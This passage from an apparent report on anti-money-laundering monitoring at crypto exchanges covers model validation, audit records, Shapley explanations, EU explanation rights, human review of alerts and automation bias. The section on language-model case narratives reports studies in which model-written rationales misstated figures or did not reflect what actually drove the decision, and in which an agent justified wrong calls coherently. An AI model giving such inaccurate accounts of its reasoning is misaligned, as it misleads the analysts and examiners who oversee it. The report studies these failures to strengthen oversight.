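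Choosing the best of the 24 variants by test score can also exaggerate how much fraud it catches. Suppose each variant really catches 60% of fraud, and the exchange tests each on 600 known cases. Chance alone gives each measurement a typical error of 2 percentage points, so the best of the 24 could appear to catch about 64%. Because the variants share test cases, their errors would be similar and the exaggeration smaller. A validator should still test the chosen variant again on cases not used to choose it, and keep those cases where the agent cannot reach them.

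Coinbase's gates give experts control of the process, but they are not independent validation if those experts also build the models. Coinbase's account also concerns fraud, where victims complain and confirmed cases keep arriving. A money-laundering model would be retrained mostly on analysts' suspicions, so retraining it faster might only make it reproduce their habits sooner.

The validator could approve a procedure instead of each version. The exchange could then retrain monthly on new data without a full review, provided the signals stay the same and the new version passes preset tests. A new signal, threshold or use would go back for validation. Coinbase's loop looks for new signals in every cycle, so many of its updates would need the fuller review. The preset tests should also compare each version with the one the validator originally approved. If the exchange compares it only with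 last month's version and tolerates a loss of half a percentage point of recall each time, it could lose six points in a year without failing a test.

Urgent changes need a faster process. When a new fraud spreads over a weekend, customers lose money while validators review the change. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank may sometimes use a model before validation is complete if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. An exchange could let an emergency version add alerts but not suppress any, and return to the approved version on a set date unless the new one has been validated by then.

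New York's listing guidance poses the same problem on a smaller scale. If the exchange that screened Tern raised its cut-off from 50 to 60, more tokens would reach its analysts, and the exchange would probably be wise to treat this as a material change that needs the state's approval. Retraining a screening model could move as many tokens across the cut-off without changing the written policy.

### Reconstructing a past decision

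Suppose an examiner asks, eighteen months later, why Marek's alert scored 0.31. The exchange has retrained the model many times since then, the analysis company has relabelled thousands of wallets, and Marek has changed his job. If staff put his details into the current system they will get a different number. To recover the original, the exchange needs to have saved:

- the transaction as the monitor received it, and the wallet score with the date of the supplier's data;
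- the value of every signal that went into the model, including Marek's customer risk score of 40;
- the versions of the model, code and scenario, and the 25% threshold;
- the score of 0.31, the alert's place in the queue and what happened to the withdrawal;
- the analyst's evidence, decision and reasons, with times;
- the training data and test results for that version of the model, and the name of the person who approved it.

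At two kilobytes per transaction, storing the signals and scores for a million transactions a day would take about 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Training data take more space, and because they contain personal information, the exchange also has to decide how long it may keep them.

A language-model agent needs a fuller record because it can give a different answer when rerun, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model version it used. The exchange should save the agent's instructions, the documents it retrieved, each tool it used and the text it produced. *Building enterprise AI agents at Coinbase* (Dodds) describes a team that built agents for tasks including the legal review of listings and treated auditability as a design requirement. Adding such records later is much harder, because the exchange can't record inputs that the system has already discarded.

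The people who run the model should not be able to edit the log. An auditor can test the log by picking ten old decisions at random and asking someone outside the team to reproduce the scores. Explaining a score of 0.31 in terms that Marek or an examiner would understand requires separate methods.

### Whether audits test detection

Critics say compliance audits check documents rather than detection. An auditor can confirm that an exchange has a risk assessment, a memo justifying each threshold and a signed validation report, and still not know whether the exchange catches launderers. New York's certificate is open to this criticism. KPMG's *Roadmap to certification* (2017) says that firms are essentially certifying reasonable design, and a reasonably designed system can miss a lot. The Wolfsberg Group complains that banks keep adding scenarios because supervisors expect them to demonstrate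 coverage, even when the banks' own data show that these scenarios lead to hardly any escalations. The group's members would gain from lighter supervision, but they also know better than most what their monitoring finds.

An auditor needs the threshold memo and the change records to know which system to test and to repeat the test a year later. The law sometimes requires more than documents, since Section 200.15 covers effectiveness as well as compliance. BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019) reports that examiners of American banks test transactions above and below the threshold themselves, and that regulators have punished banks for letting staffing levels determine the results.

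The criticism is therefore much stronger against certification than against independent testing, although a tester can show "effectiveness" with very little evidence. New York sets no minimum recall or sample size. An auditor who read 300 unalerted transactions and found them all clean could call the system effective, even though that sample is consistent with a recall of 29%. With little effort, supervisors could require each audit report to state how many unalerted cases the auditor read, what upper bound those cases place on the rate of missed cases, and how many seeded cases the system caught without its operators knowing of the test.

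Even in a large sample, a validator can count only the errors they recognise. If Marek had forged the motorcycle advertisement and his messages with the buyer, a validator reading the file would probably have marked the case clean, as the first analyst did.

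## Explanations for analysts, customers and examiners

A log can preserve the score of 0.31 on Marek's alert, but nobody can tell from the number why the model ranked him above most other customers. Three people may want to know, each for a different purpose. The analyst who opens the alert has perhaps twenty minutes and needs facts she can investigate, such as the darknet money behind the deposit and the hurried withdrawal. Marek needs to understand a decision well enough to contest it. An examiner from the supervisory authority has to judge the whole system, including how it treats customers whose activity never triggered an alert.

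One explanation rarely serves analysts, customers and examiners alike. An analyst's version could teach a customer how to avoid the next alert, while a version that is safe to give the customer would be too vague for the analyst. An examiner could read a thousand sensible explanations of alerts without learning that the model misses most laundering, because missed cases produce no alerts. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Financial Stability Institute paper, separates local explanations, which cover one output, from global ones, which cover a model's overall behaviour. It notes that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences.

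The problem arises mainly with machine learning. If a fixed rule raises the alert, the exchange can show the rule to the analyst and the examiner, though it may have reasons not to show it to Marek.

### Shapley values for a two-signal alert

The usual way to explain a model's score is to divide it among the input signals. Shapley values do this with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation among players. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, applies the formula to models.

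Suppose a model simpler than the exchange's uses only two signals. Signal A is darknet money in the deposit, and signal B is a withdrawal within an hour.

| Signals present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.02 |
| A only | 0.10 |
| B only | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.30 |

To find A's contribution, the method adds the signals in every possible order and averages the increases from adding A. If A comes first, it raises the score by 0.08, from 0.02 to 0.10. If B is already there, A raises the score by 0.24, from 0.06 to 0.30. The average is 0.16. B adds 0.04 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, so its contribution is 0.12. The starting score and the two contributions add up to the final score (0.02 + 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.30).

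For a model with *d* signals, the contribution of signal *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other signals, |S| is the number of signals in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those signals are present. The factorials give the share of all orderings of the signals in which exactly those in S come before *i*. Twenty signals have more than a million possible sets, so the software needs shortcuts. A version called TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly for models made of decision trees. For other models, the software usually estimates the values from a sample of sets.

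The method splits any joint effect equally, which can hide it. Alone, A adds 0.08 and B adds 0.04. Together they add another 0.16, but the analyst sees separate contributions of 0.16 for A and 0.12 for B, and may not notice that most of the total comes from the combination.

The result also depends on which value the software substitutes for an absent signal, since the model needs a value for every signal. The figures above use the values of an ordinary customer, who has no darknet money and withdraws slowly. Another version uses values that usually accompany the signals already present. If 80% of customers with darknet deposits withdraw quickly, the expected score with A alone becomes 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26. If the other three scores stay the same, A's contribution rises to 0.24 and B's falls to 0.04, although the model and Marek's score have not changed. *Mitigating Explanation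 Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) also warns that correlated transaction signals can distort Shapley values. An exchange should record which version it uses, since an examiner could otherwise mistake a change of method for a change in the model.

### What the contributions leave out

A's contribution of 0.16 describes the model's arithmetic. It does not show that Marek had anything to do with the darknet market, because a drug dealer might have bought his motorcycle. It also does not show that the data are correct, because A would still contribute 0.16 if the blockchain-analysis company had attached the wrong name to the wallet.

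The contributions also don't show what would have changed the outcome. Suppose the exchange reviews alerts that score at least 0.15. Without the quick withdrawal (B), Marek would have scored 0.10, the score with A alone, and would not have had an alert. Subtracting B's contribution of 0.12 from his score of 0.30 gives 0.18, which wrongly suggests that he would.

For an examiner, staff can average the size of each signal's contribution over many cases. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, did this at OCBC, a Singapore bank, for a model that looks for money mules, whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Of 280 signals, the customer's age had the most influence, and older customers tended to score higher. Nobody could have seen this pattern in a single alert. It gives an examiner good reason to ask whether the model treats older customers fairly,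 but answering that requires error rates for each age group.

### Counterfactuals and readable models

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result. For the two-signal alert, it could be "without the quick withdrawal, the score would have been 0.10, with no alert". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this form may suit ordinary consumers better than a technical account. Their example is a mortgage applicant who learns how much less debt would have led to approval.

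Counterfactual explanations suit lending better than money-laundering checks. A lender is happy if an applicant pays off debts to qualify, but an exchange gains nothing if a launderer learns to avoid an alert by waiting a day. An alert can also have several counterfactuals, and someone has to choose among them. The most useful one for Marek concerns the wallet's link to the darknet market, because he could dispute it. Sometimes the software finds no suitable change. In Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, a system that searched for small, plausible changes found a valid one for only 58% of simulated alerts.

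A model that people can read directly needs no explanation method. Marek's customer risk score of 40 is the sum of 10, 15 and 15 points, and anyone can check each part. A decision tree with two questions, one about darknet money and one about speed, would reproduce the four scores in the table. However, an additive model that used only the separate effects of A and B would give 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.14, which is below the threshold of 0.15, so it would miss the alert. Its designers would have to notice the joint effect and add a term for it.

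Readable models also become too complex to follow as they grow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow at most about seven rules. A decision tree that used all 280 of OCBC's signals would be open to inspection but too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

### Tests of explanation methods

An explanation that changes each time it is calculated is hard to defend to an examiner. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) cites Awasthi's argument that SHAP explanations carry compliance risks that readable models do not, partly because they can differ from run to run. Even a stable explanation can be wrong, and with real data there is no known correct explanation to check it against.

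Simulated data offer a partial way round this. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) used about five million simulated bank transactions with known laundering patterns. They trained a graph neural network and used a method that marks the connections most important to each prediction. The marked connections overlapped with the true pattern by an average of 21.4%, compared with 1.0% for simpler baselines. Overlap is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. If the pattern and the explanation each contained ten transactions, an overlap of 21.4% would mean that they shared three or four.

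That would give an analyst a useful place to start, but it is far from a complete account of the scheme. A low overlap also does not prove that the method misdescribed the model, because the model may have relied on something outside the planted pattern. An accurate explanation of the model would then explain the laundering poorly.

Shahbazi and colleagues also measured the certainty of each prediction. Their procedure gives each transaction a set of plausible labels, designed to include the correct one about 90% of the time for both lawful and illicit transactions. A transaction whose set contains both labels would go to a person. These sets convey uncertainty better than a score alone, but 90% is a weak guarantee when almost every transaction is lawful. Out of a million lawful transactions, about 100,000 could receive sets without the correct label.

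### Whether explanations improve analysts' decisions

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the most realistic experiment on this question, which used card fraud at an online retailer. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed 500 real past transactions under each of seven conditions, and could approve, decline or escalate each transaction. The researchers measured the average time per decision and the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

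| What the analysts saw | Average time | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 79.2 seconds | 9.5% |
| Data and model score | 51.3 seconds | 8.9% |
| Score with TreeSHAP explanation | 67.3 seconds | 9.7% |
| Score with TreeInterpreter explanation | 65.6 seconds | 10.0% |
| Score with LIME explanation | 57.7 seconds | 11.6% |
| Score with randomly chosen signals | 56.3 seconds | 9.0% |
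| Score with irrelevant signals | 62.2 seconds | 9.7% |

TreeInterpreter and LIME also assign contributions to signals. The score made the analysts much faster. Adding real explanations slowed them down again without significantly improving their decisions, and fake explanations worked about as well as real ones. Yet analysts were sure of their decision in 27–36% of cases with a real explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone.

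The study had only three analysts, and all of them saw the explanations after the score-only cases. Practice should have made them faster by then, though, so the order is unlikely to explain the slowdown. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier experiment with the same analysts, found that explanations restored much of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw only the data and score. But half the transactions in that sample were fraudulent, and the experiment treated all errors as equally costly. The benefit disappeared when Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate of 15% and took the cost of errors into account.

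*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. Participants saw a score with one of eight versions of Shapley values, or with no explanation. Here too, no version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. The usual technical measures of a good explanation, such as whether it concentrates on a few signals, did not predict whether people found it clear or felt more confident.

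The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss in accuracy, and only one of the five datasets concerned fraud. But most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had little commercial reason to look for a negative result. An exchange that shows its analysts Shapley values should therefore run its own trial. It could take a set of alerts with well-established answers, provide explanations for a random half, and compare the analysts' decisions on the two halves. Asking analysts whether they like the explanations would not show whether the explanations improve their decisions.

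Analysts interviewed by Amarasinghe and colleagues wanted to know how the highlighted signals related to past decisions. They also wanted the interface to show them the relevant data so that they did not have to scan the whole record. For Marek's alert, a link to the bitcoin's path would probably help more than a bar labelled "0.16".

### Case narratives by language models

Bar charts of Shapley values take some training to read, so OCBC has a language model turn them into prose. For each flagged customer, the software gives the model the ten largest contributions and instructs it to mention no other signals. Analysts told Zhang and colleagues that the narratives took less effort to use and drew their attention to warning signs they might not normally monitor.

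The narratives were less reliable than that reception suggests. Evaluators graded texts from three models on 20 alerts without knowing which model had written which. The best model averaged 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness, and the worst averaged 2.55 for accuracy. The most common faults included exaggerated Shapley values, occasionally ten times too large, and misread ratios of money in to money out. All 20 customers were confirmed mules, so the test could not show how convincing a narrative would be about an innocent customer.

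People can also misread the values. Zhang and colleagues report that low account activity reduced customers' risk scores, yet they interpret this to mean that inactivity is a stronger sign of a money mule.

During a month of live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the system's alerts, compared with 61% under the old rules, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. Most of that improvement presumably came from the new scoring model. The narratives might even have inflated the 89% figure, because analysts read the reasons for suspicion before confirming each case. Nobody compared analysts' decisions with and without the narratives.

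A narrative can match the evidence and still misstate the grounds for the decision. One test is to remove an important piece of evidence that the narrative cites and run the model again. If the conclusion and the reasons stay the same, the cited evidence probably didn't affect the decision. Torres and colleagues ran this test on simulated alerts, using language models that both made the recommendation and wrote the reasons.

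| System | Citations that pointed to real evidence | Appropriate response when cited evidence was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 62% | 39% |
| With retrieved evidence | 96% | 57% |
| With retrieved evidence and counterfactual checks | 98% | 76% |

A reviewer who checked only whether the citations existed would have approved almost everything from the second system, even though the system failed the removal test 43% of the time. The third system, which the researchers designed themselves, still failed it in about a quarter of cases.

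In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave a language-model agent 60 difficult cases from simulated mobile payments, half of them fraudulent. The agent could look up the transaction, the classifier's score, the Shapley values for that score, the accounts' connections and similar past cases. It got 39 cases right, while applying a cut-off of 0.5 to the classifier's score got 43 right. The agent disagreed with the classifier in eight cases and was wrong in six, often while giving a coherent rationale.

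In one case, nine different senders had paid into the receiving account, and the classifier gave a fraud probability of 0.677. The agent described that score as the strongest evidence but wrongly judged the transaction legitimate because it resembled a legitimate past case more closely than a fraudulent one. The eight disagreements between the agent and the classifier show that a well-written rationale can accompany a wrong decision, but they are too few to prove that the agent is worse. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

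Having the model write out its reasoning does not solve this. *Co-Investigator AI*, the system for drafting suspicious activity reports, uses written reasoning steps to make its drafts transparent, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that such steps do not necessarily reflect how a language model reached its conclusion. An exchange can at least keep the original contributions beside each narrative and have ordinary software compare every figure in it with the case record. Its validators can also run the removal test on a sample.

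### The customer's right to an explanation

From 10 July 2027, customers of EU exchanges will have a specific right to an explanation of automated decisions under anti-money-laundering law. Paragraph 5 of the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), part of Regulation 2024/1624, allows decisions resulting from automated processes or AI systems on three conditions. The systems may use only data that the exchange obtained under the regulation's customer-checking rules. A human must meaningfully intervene in certain decisions, such as refusing or ending a customer relationship. Under point (c), the customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report as referred to in Article 69", meaning a suspicious transaction report.

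The right to an explanation and to challenge the decision applies to fixed rules as well as machine learning. Article 76 does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, how quickly the exchange must give it, or who decides the challenge. A list of Shapley values may not be an adequate explanation, because it would show the customer which inputs affected the score but not whether the underlying facts were right.

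Nonnemann's *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* says that the anti-money-laundering regulation supplements the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, instead of replacing it. Court rulings on the GDPR are therefore a useful guide. In one case, a phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation.

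The right conflicts with a ban on telling customers about suspicion reports. Article 73 of the same regulation forbids an exchange from disclosing that it has sent or will send a report, or that it is assessing or has assessed a customer's transactions to decide whether to send one. The ban exists because a launderer who learns of a report can move the money or destroy evidence.

The ban on disclosure is wider than the exception in Article 76. If an analyst considers reporting a customer and decides against it, there is no report for the exception to cover, but the exchange still must not disclose the assessment. The sensible reading is that the exchange should give the customer an explanation that leaves out the assessment.

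The scope of the exception is also unclear. An exchange could argue that closing an account is a decision "in relation to" a report if both rest on the same facts. That reading would remove the right in many of the cases that hurt customers most. The wording better fits a narrower reading, since it excepts the report and does not mention other decisions about the same customer. Even on that reading, the ban limits what the exchange can put in its explanation.

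American federal law also forbids firms to reveal suspicious activity reports, but it gives customers no comparable right to an explanation of a money-laundering decision.

### What the exchange can tell Marek

Suppose an EU exchange freezes Marek's account in the autumn of 2027, after his alert. What the exchange can tell him depends on what happens next.

| Situation | What Marek can learn | What the exchange leaves out |
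|---|---|---|
| An analyst is making enquiries | His withdrawal is on hold, and the exchange needs evidence of where his bitcoin came from | That it is considering a report |
| The analyst accepts his evidence | His documents answered the question, and the account is open again | That it had considered a report |
| The exchange has reported him | The account remains restricted, and he can complain | The report, and any reason that would reveal it |
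| The exchange closes his account | The closure, how to challenge it, and any separate ground, such as missing documents | The same |

The request for evidence gives Marek much of the information an explanation would, because it identifies the fact in doubt. He can respond with the advertisement and messages about his motorcycle. The exchange can also let him correct ordinary facts about himself, such as an outdated occupation, without discussing suspicion.

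The exchange has a separate reason to withhold the 25% threshold and the model's details, even when no report exists. *TRACK* (2026), which presents a model for detecting suspicious accounts, warns that publishing detailed detection methods may help criminals evade detection. This is a reason to leave out settings, but a poor one for refusing to identify a fact that Marek could correct.

An exchange can reveal that it has reported a customer by withholding an explanation. Suppose it freezes 1,000 accounts in a year and reports 100 of the customers. If it promptly gives the other 900 a full explanation, the remaining 100 can infer that they were reported. If all 1,000 receive the same short notice, the notice reveals nothing, but 900 people get less information than the exchange could lawfully give them. A reasonable compromise is to send everyone the same notice at first and explain more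 when an account reopens. A long wait would still hint at a report, because reported customers would make up a growing share of those still waiting.

If Marek challenges a restriction that follows a report, the exchange could have someone who took no part in the decision review the complete file. The reviewer might find that the analysis company has since corrected the wallet's label, and lift the restriction. Marek would get the right result without seeing the case against him, so this is a weak form of challenge, though better than a standard letter.

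### Accuracy against explainability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that financial authorities should sometimes accept a model that nobody can fully explain. Authorities would first ask firms to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. If the complex model performed "unambiguously and significantly better", authorities could waive part of their explainability standards, depending on how risky the use was and provided the gap in explainability was limited. Firms would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, output monitoring, human oversight and automatic cut-outs. For high-impact uses, they would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

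They argue that banning models that are hard to explain also has drawbacks. An exchange that has to keep a less effective monitor because it is easier to understand will catch fewer launderers and delay more innocent customers. Under risk-based rules, a model that is hard to explain also tends to receive a higher risk rating and therefore closer scrutiny. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it ironic that these rules make explainability matter most for the models that lack it. Authorities already differ on models from outside suppliers. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers such a model unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it, whereas Japan's guidance accepts that firms may have to validate a supplier's model with the best information available.

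Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have questioned whether the trade-off exists, arguing that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge. Results on financial crime are mixed. On Shahbazi and colleagues' simulated data, the graph network scored 65% on a summary measure of precision and recall, compared with 38% for a conventional tree-based model. But when Sharma added 69 signals about accounts' connections to a fraud model with only ten, the same kind of measure fell from 76.8% to 76.1%. Neither comparison included a model simple enough to read directly.

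Proving better performance would be the hardest condition for an exchange to meet, because it rarely learns who was laundering money. To show that a new monitor was "unambiguously" better, the exchange would need large samples of transactions that triggered no alerts, as well as higher precision.

A waiver is easier to defend for a model that only adds alerts to an analyst's queue. The analyst can check the path of Marek's bitcoin without knowing exactly why the model scored him at 0.31, and an unexplained false alarm takes up her time and delays a customer. A model that closes alerts should be given less tolerance, because no analyst looks at the facts and the exchange may never discover a mistake. In either case, a supervisor's waiver could not exempt an EU exchange from Article 76, which makes no exception for models that perform well.

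## Human review and the power to override

The EU regulation that will give Marek a right to an explanation will also require a person to take part in some decisions about him. The requirement applies whether the exchange's software uses fixed rules or machine learning. An exchange could nominally comply by adding an "approve" button, so the hard part is making sure that whoever presses it has checked the case.

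### The decisions that need a person

From 10 July 2027, Article 76(5)(b) will require "meaningful human intervention" when an automated process leads to certain decisions. The European Union text covers decisions:

- to begin, refuse or continue a business relationship with a customer;
- to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, which is one outside a continuing relationship;
- to increase or decrease the extent of the checks on a customer.

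The person must ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, but the regulation does not define "meaningful".

The duty covers acceptances as well as refusals. If an exchange's software opens 5,000 accounts a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each, the reviews take about 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for 21 people. Checking only a sample would be hard to defend, because the text applies to "any decision" of these kinds.

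Changes to a customer's risk score can also require human review. Marek's 40 points put him in the medium band. If new facts moved him into the high band and the software then required more documents, a person would need to review the change because it would increase the checks on him, even though the score is only a sum. Moving him into the low band would also require human review.

Holding Marek's withdrawal is different. He has an account, so the withdrawal is not an occasional transaction, and a hold of a few hours does not end his relationship with the exchange. A hold of several months might, because an account he cannot withdraw from is of little use to him. AMLA's draft monitoring guidelines allowed for "temporary" suspensions. The Electronic Money Association, a trade body whose members include Coinbase and Kraken, objected in its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft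 Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026) that the draft did not define how long a suspension could last. Without a limit, software could in effect close an account without anyone deciding to close it.

### Whether a model may close alerts alone

Article 76(5)(b) does not mention raising or closing an alert. Raising one has no direct effect on the customer, so few people would argue that it needs human approval. Closing one is more controversial, because it may be the last chance for anyone to notice a crime.

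The case for letting a model close alerts rests partly on the structure of the article, which allows automated decisions in general and then requires human intervention in some of them. This implies that software may make the rest. If a model closes Marek's alert, he keeps his account, his withdrawal goes ahead and the checks on him stay the same. The volume of work also supports this reading, as Nonnemann considers it unrealistic for a large institution to review every customer or transaction by hand.

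The opposing case relies on the reference to customer checks. Those checks, listed in Article 20 of the regulation, include continuing scrutiny of the customer's transactions. A model that closes an alert ends the scrutiny of that transaction, so it arguably decreases the extent of the checks. One could also argue that each closure is a decision to keep the customer.

The second argument is too broad, since it would require a person to approve every transaction that raises no alert. The first is better but probably fails for a single alert, because the exchange has applied its usual scrutiny and found nothing. It is stronger against a general setting. If the exchange configured the model to close every alert below €1,000 for low-risk customers, it would monitor a whole group less, so a person should have to approve that change. A person should also intervene if closing an alert automatically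 lowers the customer's risk score enough to reduce later checks on them.

According to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, AMLA's June 2026 draft would let a firm close an alert automatically only if automated analysis found no suspicious or unusual activity and no other material risk indicator. On a strict reading, this would rule out closing Marek's alert automatically, because the darknet money in his deposit is itself a material risk indicator, however low the model's score. An alert about an unusually large deposit would be easier to close if the software could match the deposit to a house sale the customer had already documented.

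Abbott Pugh (2026) reports in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* that AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December. An exchange should take its conditions for automatic closure from that version, not the draft. AMLA issued the guidelines under Article 26, which covers monitoring, so they cannot settle what "human intervention" means in Article 76.

BlockSec's *Is It Legal to Auto-Close Crypto Compliance Alerts?*, a crypto security company's blog post, treats closing an alert about a known internal wallet under a documented rule as routine. It treats closing an alert about a high-risk country because of a score that nobody can reproduce as a weakness in the programme. An exchange could reasonably begin with the first kind and extend automatic closure only as its tests justify. The duty to report suspicions would still apply. It also covers cases where a firm has reasonable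 grounds for suspicion, so an exchange could breach it through an alert that no employee read.

These arguments concern money laundering. For market-abuse alerts, the exchange has to satisfy the separate requirement of "human analysis".

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Automated processing includes systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that use machine learning.

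Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to a decision if the human step is only a token one. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. European data protection authorities expect a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Meelo, a vendor of identity and fraud checks, draws the same condition from the Uber case.

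The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely a woman was to repay, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had little protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have been required to.

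The judgment could also affect a company that sells wallet scores. Suppose such a company rates 1,000 wallets as high-risk, and an exchange's analysts restrict the customer accounts linked to 970 of them. The analysts formally make the decisions, but they draw strongly on the score. The court set no percentage, though the German court that referred the SCHUFA case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If the analysts restricted only 300 accounts after asking customers for evidence, the score would look much more like advice.

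SCHUFA rated a named woman, whereas a blockchain-analysis company rates a wallet address whose owner it may not know, and the suspicious wallet in Marek's case belongs to someone else. The supplier could therefore argue that it made no decision about Marek. It could also cite a 2025 Court of Justice ruling that whether coded data count as personal can depend on whether the holder can realistically identify the person. These arguments would be weaker if the exchange sent the supplier Marek's own withdrawal address with a customer number and received a rating of him in return.

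If the supplier's score counted as a decision, the supplier would need an exception of its own. Article 76 might not provide one, because it authorises decisions by firms with anti-money-laundering duties, and a company that only sells scores normally has no such duties. The exchange can reduce this risk by having its analysts base their decisions on evidence that the score does not contain.

Privacy First goes further than these cases. It told AMLA to delete a paragraph on automated tools because "automated risk profiling currently is prohibited". That overstates the law, since Article 22 restricts certain decisions, and a score that helps an analyst choose where to look may not be one. But the objection has merit for the period before July 2027, when an exchange that freezes accounts automatically has to find its legal authority in national law, which may not provide any.

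Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in 2025. It now allows most fully automated decisions if the firm provides safeguards, including human intervention when the person asks for it.

### The hours that review takes

At 20 minutes each, the 24,000 alerts in the earlier example take 8,000 hours to review. If that is one month's work, and an analyst has 130 hours a month after meetings, training and leave, the exchange needs 62 analysts.

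An exchange with only 20 analysts has 2,600 hours for review. The analysts could spend six and a half minutes on each of the 24,000 alerts, or a model could close the 16,200 lowest-ranked alerts and leave the analysts the full 20 minutes for each of the other 7,800. Having a person see every alert is not necessarily safer. About 4,050 of the alerts are justified, and the exchange would lose 405 of those cases whether hurried analysts wrongly closed 10% of them or the model ranked 10% of them too low for review.

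To find out which option loses more justified alerts, the exchange could have analysts properly review a random sample of 1,000 of the 16,200 alerts. The sample should contain about 25 justified alerts, since there are 405 in the full set. The review would take 333 hours, or 13% of the team's time, and the exchange would have to take those hours from other alerts or hire two or three more people. It should test the hurried reviews in the same way, because an exchange that refuses to automate closure but never checks its analysts' work has no evidence that it chose the safer method.

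Some teams have much more time for each alert. Zhang and colleagues report that three full-time analysts at the bank OCBC handled the money-mule system's 302 monthly alerts. If they did nothing else, they could have spent more than an hour on each one. This extra time, as well as the model, may help explain the high share of alerts they confirmed.

Review also has to happen early enough to change the outcome. The Electronic Money Association told AMLA that most payment firms monitor mainly after a transaction, to avoid delaying legitimate payments. If a reviewer finds a problem with a bitcoin withdrawal the next day, they can report it and restrict the account, but they can't get the coins back.

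### Experiments on people who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It can lead people to follow incorrect advice, as when an analyst accepts a wrong recommendation to close Marek's alert. It can also lead them to overlook a problem that the machine did not flag. This second mistake is harder to study in monitoring, because analysts rarely look at transactions without alerts.

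No published experiment appears to have measured how often anti-money-laundering analysts wrongly accept a model's recommendation to close an alert. The closest evidence is from the three card-fraud analysts in the experiment on explanations. They worked faster with a model's score and lost no more revenue than without it, so the time saved was not in itself a sign of bias.

In a larger experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The centre reported in 2025 that the participants followed a discriminatory system about as readily as a fair one. This suggests that reviewers may not notice when a model treats one group of customers unfairly, since the pattern may be invisible in any single case.

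Other experiments come from further afield but measure the bias more directly.

| Study | Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Pathology experts, 560 assessments with AI advice | Wrong advice reversed a correct judgement in 38 (7%) |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | US military cadets and the general public, easy identification tasks with wrong AI advice | Cadets followed it 8.3% of the time, the public 18.2% |

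In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. Advice from an AI led them to correct 29 of their own mistakes. Time pressure did not make them accept wrong advice more often, but their errors became larger. Rushed analysts at an exchange could likewise make worse mistakes, even if they accept a model's wrong advice no more often.

The figures from *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants. They suggest that training or professional responsibility may help, although cadets differ from the public in many other ways. The two studies' percentages are not comparable, because the cadets' figure counts only cases where the advice was wrong, while the pathologists' figure also includes cases where it was right.

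*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine earlier studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. Three of the nine gave experts realistic work, and they found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that did not find it all used experts on tasks that suited them. Exchange analysts are experts too, but few experiments reproduce their working conditions, in which they repeat the same task hundreds of times a month and seldom learn whether they were right.

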